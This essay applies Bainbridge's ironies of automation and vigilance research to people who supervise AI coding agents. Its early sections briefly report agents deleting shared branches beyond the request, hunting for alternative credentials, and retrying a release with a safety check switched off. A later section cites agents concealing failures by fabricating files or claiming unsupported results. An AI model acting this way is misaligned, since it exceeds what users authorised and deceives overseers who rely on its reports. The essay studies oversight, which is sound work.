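# Ironies of automation and the decline of attention in people who supervise AI agents

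## What does a person supervising an AI agent have to do?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, without a person specifying each step. Its supervisor is the person whose job is to notice and correct its errors. People supervised machines long before AI agents existed, at radar screens, in cockpits and in the control rooms of power stations. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job leaves people with the parts they do worst, which are watching a system that seldom fails and taking over when it does. She called such results ironies of automation. Whether they recur with AI agents depends a good deal on what the supervisor is doing, because people use "oversight" for several different jobs.

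### One session with a coding agent

A programmer using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, might ask it to fix a billing program that rounds some invoices wrongly. In one turn, the agent searches the project's files, reads the ones that look relevant, edits two of them, runs the tests, finds that one fails, edits again, reruns the tests and reports what it did. The programmer reads the report, or some of it, and then asks the agent to clean up the old branches, which are parallel copies of the code where people keep unfinished work. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks out those whose names fit a pattern and issues a command to delete them, though the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

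The invoice example is invented, but the one about branches comes from Anthropic's internal log of incidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes other cases from the same log. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for another credential that would work. In another, an agent's attempt to release software failed a safety check, so it tried again with the check switched off. Anthropic's engineers attributed these cases to overeagerness. The agent was trying to help and went further than the user had authorised.

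For the size of a normal session there is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions. A typical session has about four turns. Each request sets off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100, and the agent writes about 2,400 words per turn. So a session comes to some 40 actions and close to 10,000 words. An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), put the median turn at about 45 seconds. At 250 words a minute, a person needs nearly ten minutes to read what the agent writes in an average turn. (Means and medians do not mix cleanly, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.)

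### Four jobs that share one name

**Approving single actions.** By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The supervisor has to catch any action that would do damage or go beyond the request, like the deletion of the shared branches. Nobody has a good figure for how often such actions come up. The closest is Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, based on nearly a million individual tool calls by agents that its customers had built. The harmful share of these is presumably smaller still, since Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which is usually what the user wanted. But reversible actions can also do harm, and the estimate relies on a model's classifications. The supervisor can take as long as they like because the agent waits, but the work stands still until they answer, which creates pressure. In practice, users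 accept 93% of the requests.

A user who **watches a run live** lets the agent act without asking and reads along, ready to interrupt. They look for the same errors as someone approving each action, and also for an agent heading in the wrong direction. Anthropic found that new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrected the agent. In others, the agent was slow, or the user had enough help and wanted to continue alone. Users therefore supplied context or made corrections in about two or three turns out of a hundred, which counts only the problems they noticed. When an agent takes ten actions in 45 seconds, the user has four or five seconds for each, and a deletion may finish before they have read the command.

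**Reviewing finished work.** The reviewer looks for silent defects, errors that no failed test or warning reveals. For example, invoices may now round correctly except in currencies that have no cents. The frequency of such defects is hard to estimate. In Anthropic's analysis, in which a model graded each session, 91–92% of sessions succeeded at least in part when the user had at least intermediate expertise, but only 28–33% reached "verified" success, with hard evidence such as passing tests. In about six in ten sessions, then, the work partly succeeded or was never verified, and the reviewer has to find out which. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's study of its own workforce, reports that people there later deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code. This suggests that agents' error rate is similar to people's, at least for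 defects that somebody eventually finds. Reviewers set their own pace, but they are limited by the amount they have to read.

**Answering when the agent is stuck.** In Anthropic's sample, when the agent stopped itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to ask for a missing password or other access (12%). On complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The agent can also be forced to stop. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model approves or refuses actions in the user's place, and after it has refused three in a row, or 20 in all, the system halts the agent and hands the session to the user. The person answering has to notice when a question rests on a wrong premise, such as when the agent offers two ways of rounding invoices and both are wrong. The agent will wait as long as necessary, but the person has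 to reconstruct what happened before answering, and other agents may be waiting too. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an engineer who says minor and serious requests sound equally urgent, and compares the agents to children, where the one who wants a juice box opened sounds as alarmed as the one who is bleeding.

Of the four, live watching is the most like a radar watch. A radar operator looks at a screen for hours for a faint blip that may never appear, and must notice it without a prompt before it fades. Only a small part of live watching is like this. A turn of 45 seconds is too short to count as a watch, and in January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand ran past 45 minutes, though the share is probably higher now. Answering a stuck agent is the least like radar, because the agent alerts the supervisor, provided it has detected that it is stuck.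 Approving is closer to screening baggage at an airport, because the supervisor knows from the prompt that a decision is due, but not whether this is the bad one. Reviewing is more like proofreading.

One person often does all of this at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users of agents grant permissions, check accuracy and try to foresee consequences while also trying to get their own work done. These jobs tire people in opposite ways. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes the burden of having too much to verify from the dullness of having too little to do, and thinks the same person can suffer both on the same day. Shorter reports would ease only the burden of verification.

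### How much of this work there is

The most detailed figures come from a single, unusual company, Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied its staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and found that by August 2026 agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the study that the share of those sessions that employees devoted to "meta-work", roughly managing agents, rose from 10% to 22%. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, says that the rise took six months.

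The 22% is a share of sessions, not of working time. According to Park, an automatic classifier processed 2,000 one-line summaries of chats and marked those about writing instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing for other agents, monitoring them, or documenting ways of working. The figure includes some work that is hardly supervision, such as writing the instructions. It also leaves out a lot of supervision, because when a programmer approves forty commands while fixing the invoices, the classifier counts the session only as fixing invoices.

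Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long a person would need, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein gives the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers cannot read everything and have to choose what to review. The study also found that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. That figure deserves less weight because, as Neely notes, it includes time when an agent sits idle after its user has gone home for the night.

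Less is known about how people outside Anthropic supervise agents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In Anthropic's sample of tool use by its customers' agents, nearly half was for software engineering, and a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of cases. Most of what is known about supervising agents is therefore about programmers.

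### Measuring how well a supervisor does

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. The supervisor stops 8 of the harmful actions and 50 harmless ones.

| | Supervisor stops it | Supervisor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 8 (hits) | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless action | 50 (false alarms) | 940 (correct passes) | 990 |

The hit rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 50 out of 990, about 5%. Those rates are respectable, but they feel different to the supervisor, because only 8 of the 58 stops were justified, about one in seven. Counting correct decisions doesn't help either, because this supervisor makes 948 of them, while someone who approved all 1,000 actions without reading them would make 990.

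Psychologists therefore split performance into two parts. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well an observer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the observer wants before stopping anything. Both come from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the supervisor in the table, z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −1.64, so d′ is 2.48 and c is 0.40. A d′ of zero would mean the supervisor was guessing. A c above zero means the supervisor has a conservative criterion and leans towards letting things through.

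Separating d′ from c matters once performance drops. Suppose that an hour later the supervisor catches only 5 of 10 harmful actions. If false alarms have fallen from 50 to about 7, d′ is still 2.48 and c has risen to 1.24, so the supervisor can tell good actions from bad as well as before but has become more reluctant to stop the agent. If there are still 50 false alarms, d′ has fallen to 1.64, and the supervisor has become worse at telling good actions from bad. The hit rate is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the false-alarm rate as well. Lapses, when the observer is not attending at all, make the cases harder to distinguish because they lower both hits and false alarms. And with only 10 harmful actions in 1,000, one extra miss moves the hit rate by ten percentage points, so measuring a real supervisor well takes a great many actions.

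### Three separate claims

Supervising an AI agent can involve long periods of monitoring, loss of skill, or declining attention without involving all three, though people who apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents tend to treat them as one claim. Someone who only helps agents when they get stuck doesn't have to monitor them for long enough to tire, but might still forget how to program. Writing code every morning might preserve a person's skill, yet they might still stop noticing errors by the afternoon.

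1. **Attention falls off within minutes.** Supervisors who watch for rare errors catch a smaller share of them as the watch goes on, a fall that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The claim is false if the share holds steady, even if it holds steady at a poor level.
2. **Supervising erodes the skill needed to step in.** People who could once have fixed the billing program themselves lose the ability through lack of practice. The claim is false if they keep it. It also gets no support from people who cannot fix the program because they never learned how.
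3. **The hardest cases go to the people least prepared for them.** Agents deal with the routine work, and what defeats them lands on someone who is out of practice or has not followed the run. The claim is false if agents mostly hand over easy things, such as a request for a password, or if the people who take the hard cases are the ones best equipped for them.

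## What did Bainbridge argue in 1983?

All three claims go back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which has under four pages of text. It discusses the people who look after automated process plants, such as refineries and power stations, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In these plants, normal running and shut-down might be automatic, while a person still handled start-up and anything abnormal. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, investigators found operator errors among the causes, and managers, designers and regulators called for plants without operators. In a 2018 tribute, also called *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counts Bainbridge among those who explained why removing operators would make matters worse.

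Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that leads to the direct opposite of what one might expect, and a paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement". Her paradox is that automating a process gives the operator a task that only someone running the process can do.

Bainbridge began by noting that designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so want to remove them. She found two ironies in this view. The first is that designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. She gave no figures, explaining that people who had collected some were reluctant to publish them because they were hard to interpret. The second is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, perhaps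 with little support in doing them.

### Five premises

Those tasks are to watch the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge gave five main reasons to expect people to do this badly.

1. **Manual skill decays without use.** When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and it settles smoothly. With a beginner, it swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge cited several studies of this difference but none of the decay itself. She inferred that someone who once ran the plant well, and has since only watched it, may now be a beginner again. They would also be taking over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.
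2. **Knowledge of the process grows only through use and feedback.** To deal with an unfamiliar fault, an operator has to invent a strategy, and that takes a good understanding of how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argued that people gain this understanding by trying things and seeing what happens, that they retain little from classroom teaching alone, and that they struggle to recall what they seldom use. Her support was thin. It consisted of an earlier paper of her own on how operators teach themselves, and an invitation to think of some subject the reader once passed an exam in and has not thought about since.
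3. **Awareness of the current state takes time to build.** Operators keep in their heads the predictions and decisions they have made about the process, more than the raw readings. Those who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act suddenly has only the minimum of information.
4. **Nobody can watch a quiet display well for more than about half an hour.** Bainbridge took this from Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, and concluded that watching for rare faults is "humanly impossible", so that alarms must do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and she thought operators would stop checking a system that had worked well for a long time. Making them log the readings doesn't help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
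5. **Nobody can check, in real time, a computer that decides better than they do.** Here Bainbridge cited no study, because the point follows from the logic of handing over a decision.

Experiments could refute everything on this list except the last item. The half-hour limit has the best evidence, although "impossible" is a strong word for a decline in performance. The observation that operators arrived early in the control room shows that they wanted time to prepare, but not how much worse they performed without it. Bainbridge relied mostly on common experience for the claim that skill and knowledge fade.

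### The impossible task

Bainbridge thought that having a person check a better decision-maker was a more serious problem than the limits of attention. If engineers can completely specify the rules for a decision, a computer can apply them faster than a person can, to more variables and with more exact criteria. The operator cannot keep up well enough to confirm that the computer is following the rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task," because if the engineers brought in the computer to make up for inadequate human judgement, nobody has grounds for preferring the operator's decision when the two disagree.

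This holds for overruling the computer on the spot, but not for all checking. As an invented example, suppose a computer gets 2% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, a person gets 5% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 decisions they will disagree 68 times, and the computer will be right in 49 of those. If the person's view always prevails, 50 errors get through instead of the computer's 20. But if every disagreement leads to a second look that finds the right answer, only one error gets through, the one they both made. So a less accurate checker can still reduce errors if there is time for the second look.

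The first look also takes a lot of work, because the person has to make all 1,000 decisions again. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Checking is worthwhile when it takes much less work than deciding. For example, someone who could not have written the billing program may still be able to check it by adding up an invoice.

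### Why the best systems may need the most training

In a plant where alarms go off all day, operators get plenty of practice at diagnosing and correcting faults. As engineers make the automation more reliable, operators lose that practice. Their skill and knowledge fade, they lose their feel for what the process is doing, and they have less reason to watch it. The faults that still occur are also likely to be unusual, since engineers will have dealt with the familiar ones. Operators then have to practice some other way, such as in a simulator, which costs money. Bainbridge called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

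The "may" matters because better automation can make a plant safer even as its operators become much worse at handling faults. Suppose it cuts faults from 100 a year to 10, while the operators go from mishandling one fault in ten to mishandling half. Mishandled faults still fall from ten a year to five. Whether more training is worth the money depends on how bad those five are, so the argument is most persuasive for systems like reactors and airliners.

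The problem may also take a generation to show. Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them. These operators had run the process by hand, so they knew how it normally behaved and could step in. Later generations would start out as monitors and never acquire those skills. Bainbridge offered no data on this, but if she was right, a trial of a new system with its first supervisors gives too favourable a picture of how later ones will cope. In the first of two blog posts titled *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen thinks AI agents are at this stage now, and that the damage isn't visible yet because most of their supervisors learned the work by doing it.

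Automation can also hide a lack of skill that it didn't cause. Strauch describes a 1994 crash at Columbus, Ohio, whose captain had twice failed a qualifying flight test after trouble with instrument approaches, which pilots fly without seeing the ground. He usually flew them on autopilot. On that aircraft the pilot still had to control the speed by hand, and in cloud and snow he let it drop until the plane stalled.

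### From plants to AI agents

Bainbridge's operators controlled physical processes that often continued while they decided what to do. People who supervise AI agents work mostly with text and code, and some of her premises apply to their work better than others.

Manual skill matters least with software, because a program such as a billing system doesn't need steadying by hand. The nearest equivalent is fluency, such as remembering a programming language's commands, and losing that does less harm. Friedrichsen, who seldom programs now, has to look up things he once knew by heart and takes much longer to finish a task, but his general experience still helps him.

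Bainbridge's premise about knowledge applies almost unchanged to AI agents. According to *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), Balepur and colleagues found that coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage had gone when they later had to extend the code without the agent. They lacked knowledge of that particular program, not the ability to program, so their position was closer to that of an operator who has never got to know the plant. Agents can give explanations on request, which plants could not, but Bainbridge had doubts about this kind of help. She wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they didn't have to think about it.

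Supervisors of agents also have to work out the current state after an absence, but they usually have time to do it. Bainbridge distinguished processes that can be shut down from those, like an aircraft in flight, that someone has to keep stable while working out what is wrong. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted reliable automatic protection. If engineers could not provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. With most agent tasks, the user can stop the agent, read the record of what it did, restore the old files and run the task again. Bainbridge ended her paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, so by her account they should do better supervising agents than working in a control room.

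There are exceptions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions, though Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions are rare. Friedrichsen, in the second part of *AI and the ironies of automation*, accepts that supervisors of agents rarely have to act within seconds, but adds that companies expect quick decisions anyway because they want superhuman output. A manager can relieve that pressure, unlike the time pressure of a failing reactor.

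An agent's supervisor also tends to start with a better picture of the job than someone who walks into a control room. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers and then looked at how others discussed their work on Reddit. Developers coped with supervision partly by putting much of their effort into planning. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that oversight began as early as when developers configured the agent. But the supervisor's picture becomes outdated if the agent departs from the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that even experienced developers treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

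The half-hour limit on watching is harder to apply to agents, because their supervisors aren't watching a display on which little happens. Park and colleagues started from an older model of supervising aircraft and industrial robots, and found that developers spend part of a task waiting, which is not a stage in that model. When developers do have something to check, it can be long. Friedrichsen describes plans of 50 to several hundred lines that are nearly always sound, but one might contain a mistake around line 123 that leads to something critical. A supervisor could miss that mistake in the first minute. Errors are rare in both settings, but with agents, people may miss them for reasons other than how long they have been watching.

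Checking a computer in real time has become harder in some ways and easier in others. Bainbridge advised that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, it should make them by methods and at a rate they can follow, even when this is less efficient. But companies adopt agents largely for their speed. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* mentions a practitioner whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Agents' output is also harder to check because a long text or program, as Mitchell and colleagues note, often has no single correct answer, whereas a plant has a target temperature at any given moment. Checking can be easier when a company uses an agent because it is fast and cheap rather than because it has better judgement, since a supervisor who disagrees with it may well be right. Tests can also do part of the checking,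 provided the agent has not altered them.

Plants had nothing like an agent's account of its own work. A pressure gauge can work independently of the controller, but an agent writes the report that its supervisor reads. The closest thing in Bainbridge's paper is automatic control that "camouflages" a failure by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and agents do not always do so. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files or reporting unsupported results. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, adds that confident, fluent language removes cues people use to decide how far to trust information, such as its source. The changed files and the log of commands provide independent evidence, but the supervisor has to go and look at them.

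The conditions for Bainbridge's final irony may already be forming. Anthropic found that its agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, giving staff less practice at stepping in.

### How later reviewers judged it

Strauch, a former investigator of transport accidents, reported that 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by late 2016. He judged the ironies "still unresolved" and linked them to accidents, including one on a cruise ship. Its senior officers gave the automatic navigation system unsuitable settings and left the bridge. The second mate, who did not know about the settings, saw the ship turning too sharply, took manual control and made the turns worse. The ship's growing swings injured 298 people. Bainbridge had described almost the same problem, in which an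 operator takes over and sets the process swinging.

But Strauch chose accidents that fit Bainbridge's argument, and a list of accidents leaves out every time an operator took over successfully. He also pointed out that the United States often had two or three major airline accidents a year when Bainbridge wrote, whereas by the time he wrote, its most recent fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013. He attributed the decline to better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. The decline counts against reading her paper as a prediction that automation makes things more dangerous overall. It does not refute her argument, since faults may have become rarer faster than operators became worse at handling them.

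Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness (knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it is likely to do next), concluded that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI. She had earlier summed up about thirty years of research as an "automation conundrum": the more automation there is and the more reliable it becomes, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. She also listed five ironies of AI. One of them, that AI is still not very intelligent, was based on the chatbots of early 2023 and is now much less convincing. The others mostly get worse as AI improves. For example, a system that keeps learning also keeps changing, so people's understanding of what it can do becomes outdated without their noticing.

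Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, saw the pattern Bainbridge described in studies of people who write and program with AI. These users shift from producing work to evaluating it, and easy tasks become easier while hard ones become harder. In one study, programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, more often failed to finish their tasks than programmers using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they finished. This was an early tool whose suggestions interrupted people as they worked, so the result is a poor guide to agents that carry out a whole task alone.

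Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, applied Bainbridge's idea to her own field, the study of how people work with machines. They argue that the field has treated human variability as a fault to remove through training, procedures and design, although many systems work only because people adapt. In one hospital study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Bainbridge's five premises are all about what operators do badly, but a designer who removed the operator for those reasons would also lose the person who makes up for the designer's mistakes.

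## How fast does attention fall when people watch for rare events?

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began during the Second World War. British aircraft were patrolling the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and an observer on each flight watched a radar screen for the small blips that indicated a submarine. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter, the observers were well trained and had obvious reasons to pay attention, but they missed more blips as a watch went on, and submarines went undetected. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem and work out how long a radar shift should last.

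### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with something like a clock face without numbers. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface one step a second and occasionally jumped two steps. Participants had to report only the double jumps. Shalev reports 12 of these in 20 minutes, or about one movement in 100, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 in half an hour, or about one in 150.

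Over a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually for the remaining 90 minutes. With 12 to 18 double jumps in half an hour, a 10% drop amounts to one or two extra misses, which is less dramatic than the experiment's reputation suggests. People were surprised that such an easy task got harder at all, and so early in the watch.

Mackworth also found that people who watched for half an hour recovered completely after half an hour's rest. Another group had to wait for telephone instructions while they watched. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when they got a call an hour in telling them to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them in advance to expect more signals then, but the warning made no difference.

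### From half an hour to a few minutes

Later accounts often say that half of the decline in attention happens within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. These figures come from Warren Teichner's *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972), which pooled 37 studies of people watching for simple visual signals. When Teichner plotted all the results on one graph, he saw no clear pattern. He blamed the starting levels, because few researchers had properly measured how many signals people could detect before the watch began. So he took each study's best score from the first half hour as its starting level, grouped the studies by that score and drew a curve through each group by eye. The average decline was about ten percentage points.

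Some of that loss comes from measuring against a best score, which is partly luck, so the next score is likely to be lower. But many researchers reported only averages over 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which hide the steepest part of a fall and make the loss look smaller. Teichner thought that none of the studies really met his standards, and about as many showed a loss of more than ten points as showed a smaller one. The 15-minute figure is a fair summary of weak data, but it shouldn't be treated as a precise limit.

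Some tasks produce a decline much sooner. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) recommends that researchers use one in which people watch a stream of images that each last 0.8 seconds, except for one in ten that lasts 1.12 seconds. People start missing the longer images within three minutes. McCarley and Yamani (2020), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, say that the decline sometimes begins within five minutes. In a 1963 experiment by Jerison, the performance of people who had to watch three displays at once declined from the first signal, instead of after the usual five or ten minutes. In tasks like these, events come every second or so, or people have to watch several sources at once, so anyone who looks away at the wrong moment misses the signal and gets no second chance to see it.

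Other tasks show little decline or none. Adams and his colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, and performance hardly fell, though people missed many signals throughout. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until detection became automatic, and their performance then held steady for the whole session. The only two radar simulations that Teichner could use also showed no decline, although in one, people detected fewer than 40% of the signals even at the start.

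Performance declines more when signals are brief. Teichner describes an experiment by Baker in which people watched a sweeping clock hand for brief pauses. When the pauses lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, performance mostly held up for the first hour or more, but with shorter pauses the losses were very large. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when signals don't vanish. This is good news for most supervisors of AI agents, since only those who watch a run live face anything like a vanishing signal.

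Shalev calls it an open question whether the decline over three minutes and the decline over an hour are the same thing, and suggests that the slower kind may be specific to long, repetitive, boring tasks. The smooth curve in textbooks describes groups. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that individuals rarely follow it, so a manager cannot use it to predict when a particular person will start missing things.

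### What makes the fall steeper

The standard attempt to explain these differences is a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) summarises. It covered 138 experimental conditions in 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, and looked only at sensitivity (d′). For each condition, See and colleagues took the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch and divided it by the typical random variation in the scores. The average was 0.71, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions.

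See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in both successive and simultaneous tasks, at slow event rates as well as fast ones. In a successive task, people judge each event against a standard they hold in memory, as when they listen to a series of tones for one that is slightly louder than the rest. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is there at once, as when one of two lights side by side is dimmer. Researchers had previously thought that sensitivity fell only in successive tasks with at least one event every 2.5 seconds.

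The effect of speed also depended on the task. When people compared sights or sounds with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest rates to 1.0 at the fastest. For letters and digits judged on the spot, it rose from almost nothing to 0.5. Faster events made the loss slightly smaller when people judged sights or sounds on the spot, or compared letters and digits with a remembered standard.

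A supervisor who checks an agent's commands against what they remember asking for is comparing symbols with a remembered standard. In tasks of this kind, the average loss was just under 0.8 at both slow and fast event rates, but that estimate comes from only eight conditions, and reading a command takes more thought than recognising a digit. If the event rate does matter, running several agents at once will matter too. An agent that takes ten actions in 45 seconds produces about 13 events a minute. Two such agents produce about 27, which is above the rate that researchers had treated as fast.

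### What declines

It is unclear whether See and colleagues measured a real loss of sensitivity. Psychologists have argued about such losses since 1963, when two teams published opposite results. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report signals as time passed but could distinguish them from non-signals as well as before. J. F. Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that paused, found that people got worse at making the distinction.

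The formulas for d′ and the criterion c in the first section worked backwards from the hit rate and false-alarm rate. Turned round, they predict those rates:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value, so it is the inverse of z. In this model, every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a signal. The amount varies between events, but it averages d′/2 for signals and −d′/2 for other events. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence is above c.

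An observer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 has a hit rate of Φ(1), or 84%, and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−1), or 16%. If the observer grows more cautious, raising c to 1, hits fall to Φ(0), or 50%, and false alarms fall to Φ(−2), or about 2%. The observer sees as well as before but no longer reports doubtful cases.

Now suppose the observer keeps the original criterion but isn't looking 40% of the time. They still catch 84% of the signals that appear while they are looking, which again comes to about 50% of all signals. False alarms fall by the same proportion, from 16% to about 10%. With those two rates, the usual formulas give a d′ of 1.3 and a c of 0.65. The observer then seems less sensitive and more cautious, although neither their sensitivity nor their criterion has changed.

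| What happened | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ calculated from the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Observer became more cautious | 50% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Observer became less sensitive | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Observer was not looking 40% of the time | 50% | 10% | 1.3 |

In most vigilance experiments, people make too few false alarms for researchers to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from greater caution. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that this undermines much of the evidence for a loss of sensitivity. If the false-alarm rate is already close to zero, it can hardly fall further when people become more cautious. The hit rate drops while the false-alarm rate appears unchanged, so the calculated d′ falls even if people are just as sensitive as before.

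The distortion can be large. Suppose d′ is 5 and c rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so that hits fall from 98% to 84%. The observer will probably make no false alarms over 100 harmless events, either before or after the change. Because z of zero is infinite, the researcher has to substitute a small number, such as half a false alarm. The calculated d′ then falls from 4.6 to 3.6, although the true d′ is still 5.

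Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by making false alarms more likely. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures in a stream of words for everyday objects, and for some participants they mixed in words for creatures that don't have four legs. Sensitivity seemed to fall over time when they analysed all the responses together, but the fall disappeared when they compared only the four-legged creatures with the other creatures, leaving only growing caution. Fraulini and colleagues objected to both the theory and the method. Klein and Feltmate partly agree with Fraulini and colleagues. They accept that few false alarms, or lapses, can make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't, but they think Thomson and colleagues ignored much older research and went too far in dismissing losses of sensitivity altogether.

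The experiment in *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* (Haubert, Walsh and colleagues, 2018) shows how hard it is to tell a loss of sensitivity from lapses of attention in ordinary data. People looked at simplified radar pictures for 40 minutes, one every two seconds, and pressed a key when two aircraft were on a collision course. Between the first ten minutes and the last, the sensitivity measure d′ fell from 3.88 to 3.22 and the response criterion c rose from 0.22 to 0.43, meaning people became more reluctant to respond. Converted back to rates, these averages imply that hits fell from about 96% to 88% while false alarms stayed near 2%. A loss of sensitivity could explain this, but someone who saw as well as at the start and tuned out for 8% of the time would produce almost the same figures.

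Including signals of different strengths separates the possibilities better. Someone who has become more cautious will miss faint signals but still report obvious ones. In the example above, the observer who raised c to 1 would still catch 98% of signals twice as strong as the usual ones, while the observer who wasn't looking 40% of the time would catch only 60% of them. On a plot of detection against signal strength, caution shifts the whole curve towards stronger signals, a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top.

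McCarley and Yamani's *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021) applied this to 99 young adults, who spent 20 minutes judging whether the gap between two dots was wider than a standard. Signals were too rare to give a usable curve for each person, so McCarley and Yamani combined everyone's data in one statistical model. They found all three changes when they compared the first four minutes with the last four. People became more cautious, lapsed more often, and were less able to judge the gap.

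Later work with larger samples has confirmed the increases in caution and lapses, but mostly not the loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance*, a commentary on McCarley and Yamani's paper, applied the same kind of analysis to data from 553 people who had done a different task, and found more caution and more lapses but no clear change in sensitivity. It suggests that the results differ because McCarley and Yamani's participants had to remember the standard gap, and their memory of it may have blurred. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people judged 40 gaps a minute between dots in a flickering background. The researchers had chosen these conditions to provoke a loss of sensitivity, but their models gave decisive evidence against one. They also reanalysed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity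 to a fault in the statistical model.

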